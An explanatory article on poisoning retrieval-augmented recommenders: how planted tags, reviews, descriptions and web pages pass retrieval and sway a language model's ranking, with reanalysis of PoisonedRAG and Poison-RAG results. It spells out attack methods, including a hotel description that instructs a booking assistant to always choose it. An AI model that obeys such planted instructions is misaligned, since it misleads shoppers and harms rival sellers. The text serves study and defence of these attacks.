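# Poisoning Item Records, Tags and Reviews in Retrieval-Augmented Recommenders

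## What is a retrieval-augmented recommender, and who can write its records?

A recommender system picks a few items for each person from a catalogue too large to browse. For a long time, these systems learned mainly from behaviour such as ratings, clicks and purchases, and predicted what a person would like from what similar people had liked. A retrieval-augmented recommender also uses text. It searches a knowledge base of item descriptions, tags, reviews and sometimes web pages for the entries that best match a user's tastes or question. It then gives them to a large language model, which chooses or ranks the items and often explains the choice. The technique comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on documents found by a search as well as on its training.

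The people who write the text a recommender retrieves often have a stake in what it recommends. When a seller edits a description or a competitor posts a review, they are writing text that the model will later use to choose between their products. Adding or altering text to change the recommendations is called poisoning the knowledge base, and each record, tag, review or page planted or altered for this purpose is a poisoned entry.

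### One request, from profile to list

*Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) uses a small film catalogue built from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The researchers kept only users with 20 to 100 ratings, which left 365 users, 3,079 films and 16,823 ratings. Each film has an item record with a title, genres and tags that users supplied. About 70% of the films had no tags, so the researchers also made a fuller version of the catalogue, for which OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a description of each film from its title and genres, and a keyword extractor drew tags from the description. The horror film *Planet Terror* went from no tags to five: cherry (the heroine's name), zombie, survival, chaos and mutant.

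Before any user arrives, an embedding model turns every record into an embedding, a long list of numbers, which the system stores in a database. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system also needs an embedding for the user. Nazary and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the films each user had rated, giving more weight either to those with higher ratings or to more recent ones. A shop assistant uses the embedding of the customer's typed question instead.

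The retriever now compares the user's vector with every film's vector. Retrievers differ in how they score a match, but the common choice for text is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,i)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_u\cdot\mathbf{e}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_u$ is the user's embedding and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the item's. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are perpendicular.

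Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The user's vector is (0.8, 0.6), film A's is (0.6, 0.8) and film B's is (0, 1). Film A scores 0.96 and film B scores 0.60. If somebody rewrites film B's tags and its vector moves to (0.28, 0.96), its score rises to 0.80, although neither the film nor the user has changed.

The retriever sorts the catalogue by score and passes on the top N films. The system puts their texts into a prompt with the user's profile or question, and the language model returns a ranked list of k films, ten in the Poison-RAG experiments. This last step is called reranking. A film outside the top N never reaches the language model, so a poisoned entry has to pass the retriever and then rank high in the model's list.

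### Two systems in use

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, launched in 2024, is one such system. It retrieves customer reviews, catalogue entries and community questions and answers before it composes a reply, according to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon's GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*. Amazon Science calls these sources reliable, though sellers and customers write most of them. In 2025 Amazon said Rufus also retrieved from the web, including publications such as *The New York Times* and *Good Housekeeping*. More than 300 million customers used Rufus that year, an Amazon vice president told Axios (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026).

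In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to reach Rufus, but the new assistant's answers appear by default in the main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon says the assistant can write shopping guides that compare features, prices and reviews across Amazon and the web. The company also offers other retailers a similar assistant, fitted to each brand's own catalogue.

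Amazon's recommendations use more than text. The company lists price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and shopping history among its signals, and sellers can't make delivery faster by rewriting a description. Most laboratory systems lack these signals, so an attack that works on a film catalogue made of titles and tags may have much less effect on a shop like Amazon.

*CogSearch* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com with four cooperating language-model components. The first breaks the customer's request into tasks. The second searches the catalogue and the web, and condenses product descriptions and reviews into short lists of pros and cons. The third offers filters and buying advice, and the fourth reads what the others have gathered and recommends a product, with reasons. JD.com reports that in a two-week trial on 10% of live traffic,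 the ratio of orders to visitors rose by 0.41% on average, and by more than 30% for requests that call for advice, such as choosing a gift. It then deployed the system fully, through an "AI Search" entry that customers choose to open.

When Zhai and colleagues switched off web search in an offline test, experts' satisfaction with the answers to advice questions fell from 2.88 to 2.15 on a three-point scale. Web search is the source the platform controls least.

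### Who writes which text

Sellers write the titles and descriptions of their products. Amazon gives its sellers generative tools for this, which makes rewriting a listing routine. Sellers can normally change only their own records, so they can promote their own product directly but can demote a rival only by taking its place in a list of k items. A description can also contain instructions to the recommender, which security researchers call prompt injections. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel whose description tells the booking assistant always to choose that hotel.

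A reviewer cannot change a product's title, category or price, but can write about anyone's product, including a competitor's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse an assistant that reads the reviews of, say, every toaster in a shop and summarises the merits of each. A planted review can praise the toaster it describes. If the model reads all the reviews in one prompt, the review can also carry an instruction to discredit the other toasters. They propose processing each review in a separate model call that returns only fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", so that a review can affect only the product it describes. They rate the risk of planted instructions as low for a customer-service chatbot that looks things up in the company's internal documents, provided that the lookup excludes product reviews.

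Some research prototypes retrieve these texts separately. The shopping agent in *Personalization Matters* (2026) has separate retrieval branches for past dialogue, product text and user reviews, and the researchers can switch the review branch off.

Users write the tags in MovieLens, but on other platforms a model may write them. *LocalGPT* (2025) describes how Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services such as restaurants, generates tags for each merchant from its name, category and self-description. A merchant there has no tag field to edit, but can probably change the tags by rewriting the description. Similarly, a model writes JD.com's lists of pros and cons from descriptions and reviews, so the people who write those can probably influence the lists. As a partial screen, Meituan's model scores reviews on several qualities, including whether they read as promotional or machine-written,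 and the platform uses the scores to decide which reviews to show first.

Anyone can write a web page without having an account on the platform or buying anything. The page's author cannot alter the shop's own records, and the page can affect recommendations only if the recommender's search finds it. JD.com scores each page it finds by a weighted sum of relevance, authority and freshness. A new page on an unknown site presumably does badly on authority, but its author controls much of the relevance and nearly all of the freshness, so its score depends heavily on the weights.

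### How this differs from fake accounts

The older way to manipulate a recommender is to register a batch of fake customer accounts, have them rate ordinary items plausibly, and have them give the target item a top rating. A system that learns from ratings then learns to predict that people who like those ordinary items will like the target too. Because the fake ratings are in the training data, they take effect when the operator next trains or updates the model.

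Planted text can affect recommendations without any retraining. The attacker in *Poison-RAG* changes only tags, without creating accounts or altering ratings. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) explain that a RAG system moves part of its knowledge out of the model's parameters and into an external store, so whoever can write to the store can influence the output. Once the system has embedded and indexed the new entry, the next matching request can retrieve it. The delay depends on how often the operator refreshes the index and any summaries built on it. Cleaning up is also easier, at least in principle, because the operator can delete the entry.

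The contrast is less sharp in practice. Amazon trained a custom model for Rufus on its catalogue, reviews and community answers, so a planted review could be retrieved today and also enter the model's parameters in a later training run. Some recommenders also use retrieval without reading any item text. *RaSeRec* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) retrieves the histories of users with similar tastes from a memory bank that can be updated without retraining the underlying model. Nothing a seller writes reaches that system, but fake histories might, and they could take effect about as fast as a planted description does in a text-based recommender.

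### What the attacker wants and knows

Promotion means raising a chosen item's position or frequency in recommendations, and demotion means lowering it. A seller would usually want to promote their own item and might want to demote a rival's. Nazary and colleagues study an attacker with a broader goal, promoting long-tail films (those with few ratings) as a group and demoting popular ones.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A black-box attacker can only send requests and watch the output, while a white-box attacker has access to some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's weights, the stored embeddings or the language model's parameters. Arzanipour and colleagues further distinguish attackers by whether they know any of the data in the knowledge base or in the model's training set. Combining these two distinctions gives four types, from an "unaware observer" with neither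 access to the internals nor knowledge of the data to an "aware insider" with both.

The most relevant type of attacker for a shop is the "aware observer", who cannot inspect the model but knows much of the data. Product pages and reviews are public, so almost any seller qualifies. The Poison-RAG attacker also fits this type. Nazary and colleagues call the setting black-box, and the attacker sees nothing of the recommender's internals, but the method requires a copy of the catalogue and a fair idea of which films are popular. It counts how often each tag occurs among popular and among long-tail films, and one version uses BERT, a freely available language model, to compare films across the whole dataset.

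### How researchers measure the effect

Exposure records whether, and how prominently, an item appears in a user's list. The binary version is 1 if the item is on the list and 0 if not. The continuous version is $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, so a film in first place has an exposure of 1, in third place 0.5 and in seventh place one third. Nazary and colleagues build the attacker's goal from exposure. In shortened notation it reads:

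$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\,(L_u-P_u)$$

$\Gamma$ is the set of tag changes and $n$ is the number of users. $L_u$ is the total exposure of the long-tail films on the list that user $u$ gets after the attack, and $P_u$ is the total for the popular films on that list. With binary exposure, a list of ten with two long-tail films and five popular ones contributes 2 − 5 = −3. If the attack replaces one popular film with a long-tail one, the contribution rises to 3 − 4 = −1.

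Hit rate, or HR@k, is the share of users whose top-k list contains a given item. If a film appears in the top ten of 73 of the 365 users, its HR@10 is 0.20. A higher hit rate can mean a more successful attack, if the item is one the attacker wants to promote, or better recommendations, if it is one the user is known to have liked. *Poison-RAG* uses hit rate to measure recommendation quality, with separate figures for popular, mid-tail and long-tail films.

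nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of order. Each relevant item earns $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and the total is divided by the best total that any ordering could reach. If a user would like two films and they stand first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or about 0.92.

Popularity lift compares the average popularity of the recommended items with a reference level. A lift of 1.2 means that the recommended films are 20% more popular than the reference. Studies use different references. In the Poison-RAG results, the lift in every setting equals the mean popularity of the recommended films divided by about 28.74. If popularity there means the number of ratings, this divisor is far above the catalogue's average of 5.46 ratings per film, so it is more likely the average popularity of the films that users had already rated.

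Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the recommender does what the attacker wanted. If the planted film ranks first for 40 of 100 requests for a horror film, the rate is 40%. Studies define success differently, so an attack that gets its item into the top ten 80% of the time may be weaker than one that gets it into first place 40% of the time.

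## How does planted text get fetched and then recommended?

An attack that works on 20% of users may be failing on the other 80% at either retrieval or recommendation. If the retriever passes the attacker's item on for every user but the language model picks it for only one in five, more persuasive text would help. If the retriever passes the item on for only one user in five and the model picks it every time, more persuasive text would do nothing, because the record has to match more users' tastes before the model reads it.

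### Two conditions, multiplied

A poisoned entry therefore has to meet two conditions. The retriever must place it in the top N for the users the attacker wants to reach, and the language model must then favour the attacker's item because of it. The chance of success is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{favoured}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

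Suppose a seller rewrites a kettle's description, and the retriever now passes it to the model for 40% of the shoppers who ask for a kettle. If the model ranks it first for half of those shoppers, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the exact success rate when the model can recommend only what the retriever fetched. But a shopping assistant may also have learned about a brand in training, and can then name a product whose record it never received.

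Many experiments test only the second factor, whether the model recommends a listing that has already been retrieved. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), a study of how to detect manipulated listings, the attacker controls one of the retrieved candidates, which number ten for almost every query. The attack succeeds if the model ranks that listing in the top k. With ten candidates and a k of three, random ordering would put it there 30% of the time, so the success rate needs to be compared with a baseline from before the attack. Estimating the effect on a whole shop would also require multiplying the success rate by the chance that the listing is retrieved. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) also addresses the second factor. Its method makes short, plausible additions to a product's text, chosen one word or word fragment at a time, to raise the product in a language model's ranking.

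*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) follows one such attack round by round. A business owner in a niche tourism market edits the business's own website, and the researchers use Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as attacker, recommender and judge. Before any edits, the recommender left the business out and named three rivals, citing their review counts, star ratings and platform badges. Broad promotional claims earned the business an honourable mention in the first of nine rounds, but it dropped out in the second, third, fifth and eighth. It eventually reached first place with specific claims that looked like evidence. The researchers picked this run because it succeeded, so it shows how edits can change the model's recommendation but not how often they do. The attacker also edited a saved copy of the page, so the run doesn't show whether a live search would have found it.

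### Where the two conditions come from

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set out the two conditions for question answering, calling them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook, then adds texts to the knowledge base so that the system gives that answer. The attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the system's language model. Nazary and colleagues applied the similarly named *Poison-RAG* to films about a year later.

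The two conditions, being retrieved and producing the false answer, can conflict. A text identical to the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer, so Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts. One is a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. GPT-4 writes it, and the attacker tests it by asking a model the question with only that passage as context. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to a limit of 50. On average, one to three attempts were enough. The other part goes in front of the passage to get the text retrieved. A black-box attacker copies the question for this part, while a white-box attacker can optimise it against the retriever's parameters.

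In the peer-reviewed version of *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested their attack on three public question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose knowledge bases hold 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts respectively. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions per set, and the retriever fetched five texts per question. Without poisoning, Google's PaLM 2 model answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. Under the black-box attack, it gave the attacker's false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them.

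Those rates come from models that are now several generations old, but the tests that separate the two conditions are still useful. When Zou and colleagues planted only the copied question, it filled all five slots, yet the model gave the false answer at most 6% of the time. When they planted only the passages, these filled 48% of the slots on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO, and the attack's success rate fell to 69% and 57%. On HotpotQA, the passages alone filled 99% of the slots and misled the model every time, so the copied question added nothing there.

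The researchers then fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the model received. This measures the second factor of the formula directly, here for the black-box attack:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

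One planted text among four genuine ones was enough for the attack to succeed about half the time. This may still be consistent with *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which claims that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the fetched texts that contain the correct answer. Genuine texts don't always contain the answer, and if none of the four does, the planted text is the only one that answers the question.

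Later results support this reading. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the black-box attack on Natural Questions. Their score for how well the planted texts reached the model was 0.96, the same as in the original study, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time instead of 97%. Part of that gap may come from how each team counted successes. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the model went on to correct it, and when they checked by hand, the figure for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses.

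Zhang and colleagues then added more texts with correct answers to the knowledge base, in two sizes. The medium addition lowered the retrieval score to 0.48 and the success rate to 11%, and the large one lowered them to 0.19 and 3%. In the original study, two planted texts out of five were enough for 76% success on the same questions, so losing half the slots can't explain the fall to 11%. The contents of the other slots matter a great deal, and a catalogue with many good matches for each request should be harder to poison than the first results suggested.

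The generation condition can also fail when the attacker controls every retrieved slot. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the planted text gave a false name for a chemical ion but mentioned that people usually call it the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct name. Similarly, a seller who names a better-known rival to claim superiority may lead the model to recommend the rival.

### Winning one audience can lose another

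The attacker in PoisonedRAG knows the exact question and needs to affect only that one. Among 1,000 other questions, the retriever fetched black-box planted texts for only 0.3%. A seller, by contrast, usually wants a single record to reach as many people as possible.

When a recommender retrieves items using a user's profile, the attacker has no question to copy into the planted text. With Nazary and colleagues' recency weighting, a film rated 100 time units ago counts about 30% as much as one rated now. The vector the attacker has to match therefore changes whenever the user rates something new.

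In this invented example, one record has to match two users, A and B. A text's embedding is the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by each part's share of the text. The target film's record has the embedding (0, 1). A's profile is (0.8, 0.6) and B's is (0, 1), and a film needs a similarity of at least 0.90 to make either user's top N. The film scores 0.60 with A and 1.00 with B, so only B's list includes it.

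The attacker now mixes in text borrowed from films of another kind, whose embedding is (1, 0), until it makes up 40% of the record:

$$0.6\,(0,1)+0.4\,(1,0)=(0.4,\,0.6)$$

This vector has length $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.72$. Its similarity to A is $(0.8\times0.4+0.6\times0.6)/0.72\approx 0.94$, and its similarity to B is $0.6/0.72\approx 0.83$. The film enters A's list and drops out of B's.

| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Whose top N? |
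|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| With 40% borrowed text | 0.94 | 0.83 | A |

Borrowing less text doesn't help. With 33% borrowed text, the film scores 0.892 with A and 0.897 with B and misses both lists. It stays on B's list only while the borrowed share is below about 32.6%, and it gets onto A's list only from about 34%.

A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8 degrees, so two profiles that both lie within that angle of the same record can be at most 51.7 degrees apart. One record can therefore reach two users with a cutoff of $c$ only if the similarity between the users is at least $2c^2-1$. For a cutoff of 0.90 that minimum is 0.62, and A and B have a similarity of 0.60, so no single record can reach both. The rule also holds for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. If the cutoff were 0.85, the record with 33% borrowed text would reach both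 users.

The edit may still be worthwhile even though it loses B. If 300 of 365 users had A's tastes and 65 had B's, it would raise the share of users whose top N includes the film from 18% to 82%. Editing a film that already appeals to the larger group would help much less, and a change that attracts a few new users could lose many existing ones.

In real systems, an embedding model processes a record's words together, so borrowed text may shift the vector by more or less than its share of the words. The cutoff also varies, because it is the score of the Nth best entry for each user. It is higher when many items suit the user well, and it rises if rival sellers tune their records too.

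Arzanipour and colleagues describe a retriever that adds random noise to every score before picking the top k, to stop outsiders from working out whether a particular document is in the store. An entry just short of the cutoff would sometimes be retrieved, but adding or removing any single document could change the results only slightly. That would limit the effect of one poisoned record, though the protection would weaken with each further entry an attacker planted, and enough noise to limit poisoning would presumably make the recommendations worse.

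Attackers can look for text that the recommender favours in general, so they don't have to match particular users. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) does this with recommenders that have no text store and predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. A language model rewrites the target's title, borrowing templates and style from a set of anchor titles while keeping the product recognisable. This is meant to move the title's representation towards regions that the recommender favours, as the borrowed text moved the film towards A. The attack also adds fake interaction histories, so it combines planted text with the older kind of poisoning.

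Attackers who can add several entries may be able to avoid the trade-off. Zou and colleagues planted separate texts for every question. If a shop's retriever scores each review separately, a seller could plant one review for campers and another for commuters without changing the product's own record. This would probably work less well if the system merges all the text about an item into one embedding, because text aimed at one group would then weaken the match for the other, as it does within a single description.

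### Three routes to demotion

An attacker can sometimes push an item down simply by altering its record. The edit that won over user A pushed the film out of user B's list, and an attacker could make the same edit to hide the film from B. The difficulty is getting write access. Unless the public writes the text, as with MovieLens tags, the attacker would have to be an employee with access to the catalogue or have stolen the rival seller's login. In a shop, the owner of the altered listing also has a strong reason to notice the change and reverse it. Some outside sources are more open, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

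Hostile reviews need no such access. They work mainly on the generation condition, by giving the model reasons to prefer something else, and they may even make the target more likely to be retrieved. For example, a review might complain that a toaster burns thick slices of sourdough. If the system embeds reviews together with the product record, the complaint may bring the toaster closer to a request for a sourdough toaster. Suppose the chance of retrieval rises from 50% to 60%, while the chance that the model then recommends the toaster falls from 50% to 30%. The overall chance drops from 25% to 18%, so the review still does harm, but less than a test of the model alone would suggest. Genuine reviews also compete for the model's attention, much as the added correct texts did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

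An attacker can also keep a product from being recommended without changing its record or reviews, by filling the retriever's limited slots with other items. Suppose the retriever passes on 20 products and the target ranks twelfth. Nine new entries that score above it push it to twenty-first, and the model never receives its record. The new entries only have to meet the retrieval condition, because the attacker doesn't care which of the remaining products the model recommends. But all nine must outscore the target for every audience the attacker wants to affect. An attacker can't add nine films to a film catalogue, but a marketplace seller might list nine near-copies of one product, unless the platform limits how many entries from one seller reach the model.

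PoisonedRAG succeeds partly through the same crowding, since it plants five texts and the retriever fetches five. When Zou and colleagues raised the number fetched to 50, the planted texts could make up at most a tenth of them, and black-box success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. The longer prompts also take more compute to process. A recommender that passes on more candidates is likewise harder to crowd, although the final list shown to the user stays short.

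A seller who promotes an item into that final list can't choose which rival it displaces. It usually pushes out the item in tenth place, while the market leader near the top drops by one position at most.

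## Can altered tags promote obscure items or demote popular ones?

The Poison-RAG attacker tries to promote long-tail films and demote popular ones by changing only their tags. In experiments by Nazary and colleagues, tag edits demoted popular films slightly when the records were sparse and much more after a language model had filled them out. The edits failed to promote long-tail films, which became less prominent in every setting, and some edits made popular films more prominent.

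### How the attacker picks a tag

Nazary and colleagues sort the films into popular, mid-tail and long-tail classes. The attacker gives popular films tags that are typical of long-tail films, gives long-tail films tags that are typical of popular ones, and has no goal for the mid-tail films. Each candidate tag $t$ for a film $i$ gets a score:

$$A'(t,i)=A(t)\cdot s(t,i),\qquad A(t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid c_{\text{target}})}{P(t\mid c_{\text{orig}})+\epsilon}$$

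Here $c_{\text{orig}}$ is the film's own class and $c_{\text{target}}$ is the class the attacker wants it to imitate. $P(t\mid c)$ is the tag's share of all tag uses in class $c$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A(t)$ is therefore large when the tag is much more common in the target class than in the film's own. The other factor, $s(t,i)$, is the cosine similarity between BERT's embeddings of the tag and of the film's text. It is meant to keep the edits inconspicuous, since an unrelated tag would look odd.

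Suppose an attacker wants to promote an obscure heist film. The tag "twist ending" is four times as frequent among popular films as among long-tail ones, and its similarity to the film is 0.7. The tag "superhero" is fifteen times as frequent among popular films, but its similarity is only 0.3. Multiplying the natural logarithm of each frequency ratio by the similarity gives $1.39\times0.7\approx0.97$ for "twist ending" and $2.71\times0.3\approx0.81$ for "superhero", so the attacker picks "twist ending". The attacker would pick "superhero" if its similarity were above about 0.36.

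The logarithm can also favour very rare tags. If each class has 1,000 tag uses and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, a tag that one person gave to one popular film, and that nobody gave to a long-tail film, has an $A(t)$ of about 6.9. It scores higher than "twist ending" even with a similarity of 0.2, although one person's tag is weak evidence of what popular films have in common. Nazary and colleagues don't state their value of $\epsilon$, so it is unclear how often this happened. Tags are scarce in their data. According to GroupLens (2018), the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, this version of the dataset has 3,683 tag uses across 9,742 films. The experiment used fewer than a third of those films.

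The attacker then takes the one, three or five best-scoring tags for each film. The score doesn't take individual users into account, so the method assumes that making a record look more like a popular film's brings it closer to what users want.

The attack has two versions, which differ in the pool of candidate tags. For each film, the local version uses BERT to find similar films in other popularity classes and pools their tags. The global version uses one pool for the whole catalogue, made from the tags of the opposite class. A local pool for the heist film would consist mostly of tags from popular crime films and thrillers. The global pool would also contain tags from popular cartoons and war films, and many unrelated films could get the same few tags.

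### Popularity fell a little, and long-tail films lost too

Nazary and colleagues tested both versions on the original catalogue and on one augmented with generated descriptions and tags. They used recency-weighted and rating-weighted user profiles and altered one, three or five tags per film, for a total of 24 attacked settings.

These results are for recency-weighted profiles at the retrieval stage. The attacker wants to lower popularity lift and raise long-tail coverage, which measures how far the lists reach into less popular items.

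| | No attack | Local, 1 tag | Local, 3 | Local, 5 | Global, 1 tag | Global, 3 | Global, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, original catalogue | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 1.394 | 1.624 | 1.607 |
| Lift, augmented catalogue | 1.360 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 1.199 | 1.161 |
| Coverage, original catalogue | 0.0073 | 0.0046 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 |
| Coverage, augmented catalogue | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 |

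On the original catalogue, the most effective local edits lowered the lift by 2%, from 0.9380 to 0.9191. With rating-weighted profiles, the cut was about 6%. There was little excess popularity to remove, because the lift was already below the neutral point of 1. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) instead puts the neutral point at 0, where recommendations are as popular as the films in users' profiles, and a positive lift means that the algorithm amplifies popularity. If Poison-RAG also measures popularity relative to users' own films, the local attack moved the lift from about −0.06 to −0.08 on that scale.

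The attacker intended global edits to lower the lift, but they raised it to between 1.39 and 1.62. With rating-weighted profiles, the lift almost doubled, from 0.93 to 1.85.

Long-tail coverage fell in all 24 attacked settings. Local edits cut it by more than a third on the original catalogue, and global edits cut it by about 80%. Popularity and long-tail coverage could both fall because mid-tail films took the places, although the attacker was not trying to promote them.

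### Why shared tags may have backfired

Nazary and colleagues suggest that local edits work better because they keep the tags relevant to each film. That would explain a weak global attack, but not why global edits helped popular films so much. This could be because the attack also changed the user profiles, which are averages of the films people have rated, mostly popular ones. If the recommender recomputes the profiles after the attack, they also pick up the tags planted on popular films.

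Take an invented user who has rated one popular film. Another popular film has a similarity of 0.60 to it, and a long-tail film has 0.65, so the long-tail film ranks higher. The attacker now gives both popular films the same tag, and gives the long-tail film a different one. Assume that each tag makes up 30% of the record, and that the tags' embeddings are perpendicular to each other and to the films' embeddings. The similarity between the two popular films becomes

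$$\frac{0.7^2\times0.60+0.3^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx0.66$$

The long-tail film shares no tag with the profile, so its similarity falls to $0.7^2\times0.65/0.58\approx0.55$. The popular film now ranks higher because the two popular films have become more alike and the profile has moved with them.

This would explain why a uniform pool is so much worse for the attacker than an individual one. It would also mean the attack is partly self-defeating whenever the system updates user profiles from the altered records. Researchers could test this by rerunning the attack with the profiles frozen beforehand. A real attacker can't freeze them, but if a shop builds its profiles from search queries, the altered records wouldn't change them.

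### Who gained and who lost

In the hit rates for the three classes, a hit is a film that the user is known to have liked. Every popular-film rate that Nazary and colleagues report matches a whole number out of 192, every mid-tail rate a whole number out of 178, and every long-tail rate a whole number out of 66. These are probably the numbers of users who had a held-out film of that class, so the percentages convert into people:

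| Users with a hit, before reranking | No attack | Local, 1 tag | Local, 3 | Local, 5 | Global, 1 tag | Global, 3 | Global, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, original (of 192) | 62 | 58 | 55 | 54 | 77 | 84 | 84 |
| Mid-tail, original (of 178) | 49 | 57 | 57 | 56 | 44 | 34 | 38 |
| Long-tail, original (of 66) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Popular, augmented (of 192) | 72 | 38 | 40 | 59 | 39 | 59 | 56 |
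| Mid-tail, augmented (of 178) | 62 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| Long-tail, augmented (of 66) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the original catalogue, altering one tag per film left four fewer users with a hit on popular films and eight more with a hit on mid-tail films. The drop of four is very small. Even if no other user's result for popular films changed, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. The long-tail hit rate halved, but only three fewer users got a hit.

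Hit rate is also a poor test of promotion. A long-tail film counts as a hit only if the user had already rated it, but an attacker wants to reach people who have never heard of it. Long-tail coverage is a better measure, and it shows the same failure.

In this experiment, the altered tags affected recommendations mainly by changing which films the retriever passed to the language model. The model's reranking neither corrected the attack nor made it much worse. On the original catalogue, the number of users with a popular hit in the final list of ten fell from 52 to 49 with one altered tag. On the augmented catalogue, it fell from 69 to 33, nearly the same loss as at retrieval.

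### Where does "up to 50%" come from?

Nazary and colleagues report in their abstract that local strategies "improve manipulation effectiveness by up to 50%", but they don't say which figures this summarises. The closest match is on the augmented catalogue, where altering one tag per film cut the popular films' hit rate from 0.3750 to 0.1979, a fall of 47%, or 52% after reranking. On the original catalogue, that hit rate fell by at most 13%. The 50% could also refer to the gap between the two versions of the attack, because the lift was up to 53% lower under local edits than under global edits. That comparison would overstate the local attack's effect, because the global edits had moved the lift in the wrong direction.

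On the augmented catalogue, the number of users with a popular hit fell from 72 before the attack to 38 afterwards, a drop too large to be an accident of which users were in the sample. Even in the worst case, where none of the 72 users was among the 38, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 500 times. But augmentation had already raised the count from 62 to 72. Measured against the original catalogue's 62, the fall to 38 is 39%.

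Popularity lift shows the effect of the augmentation more clearly. The generated descriptions and tags raised it from 0.94 to 1.36 without any attack, perhaps because GPT-3.5-turbo knew more about famous films and described them better. Local edits then lowered it to between 0.93 and 0.95, almost exactly its value before the augmentation. The attack seems to have undone the augmentation, which could happen if the planted tags replaced the generated ones. Nazary and colleagues describe the tags both as additions and as modifications, so the paper leaves this unclear, though their published code might resolve it. If a single planted tag replaced five generated ones, the edit was much bigger than "one altered tag" suggests. Replacement can't fully explain the results, however, because popular films ended up with far fewer hits than they had on the original catalogue.

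The advantage of local pools also shrinks on the augmented catalogue. With one altered tag, global edits left 39 users with a popular hit and local edits left 38. Global edits also lowered the popularity lift at every setting on this catalogue. So the finding that only local edits work applies to the original catalogue, where most films have no tags, but not to the augmented one, which is closer to a shop whose products all have descriptions.

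Nazary and colleagues propose augmentation as a partial defence, mainly because mid-tail films kept or improved their hit rate. But local edits reduced popular films' hits by 6% to 13% on the original catalogue and by 18% to 47% on the augmented one. An operator worried about demotion would have been better protected without augmentation, at least against this attack.

### Problems with the figures

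The paper's prose and tables disagree in places. Nazary and colleagues write that the popular films' hit rate fell from 0.3229 to 0.3021 on the augmented catalogue, but their tables give those numbers for the original one. They also write that global edits "again raise" popularity lift after augmentation, but all six relevant figures are below their baselines. The prose suggests that augmentation nearly neutralised the local attack, whereas in the tables the attack has its strongest effect on the augmented catalogue.

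The prose also wrongly labels the hit rates HR@1, the share of users whose top-ranked film was a hit. The tables include mean reciprocal rank, the average across users of 1 divided by the position of their first hit. If 32% of users had a hit in first place, the mean reciprocal rank would be at least 0.32, but it is 0.08. The rates must come from longer lists, which for the reranked results means the top ten.

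The results have no error bars or repeated runs, and one of them suggests that these would matter. On the augmented catalogue, popular films lost 34 users at retrieval when one tag was altered, but only 13 when five were altered. With five altered tags, they lost 31 users after reranking. Either the retrieval figure of 13 is a mistake or the results vary a great deal from one setting to the next.

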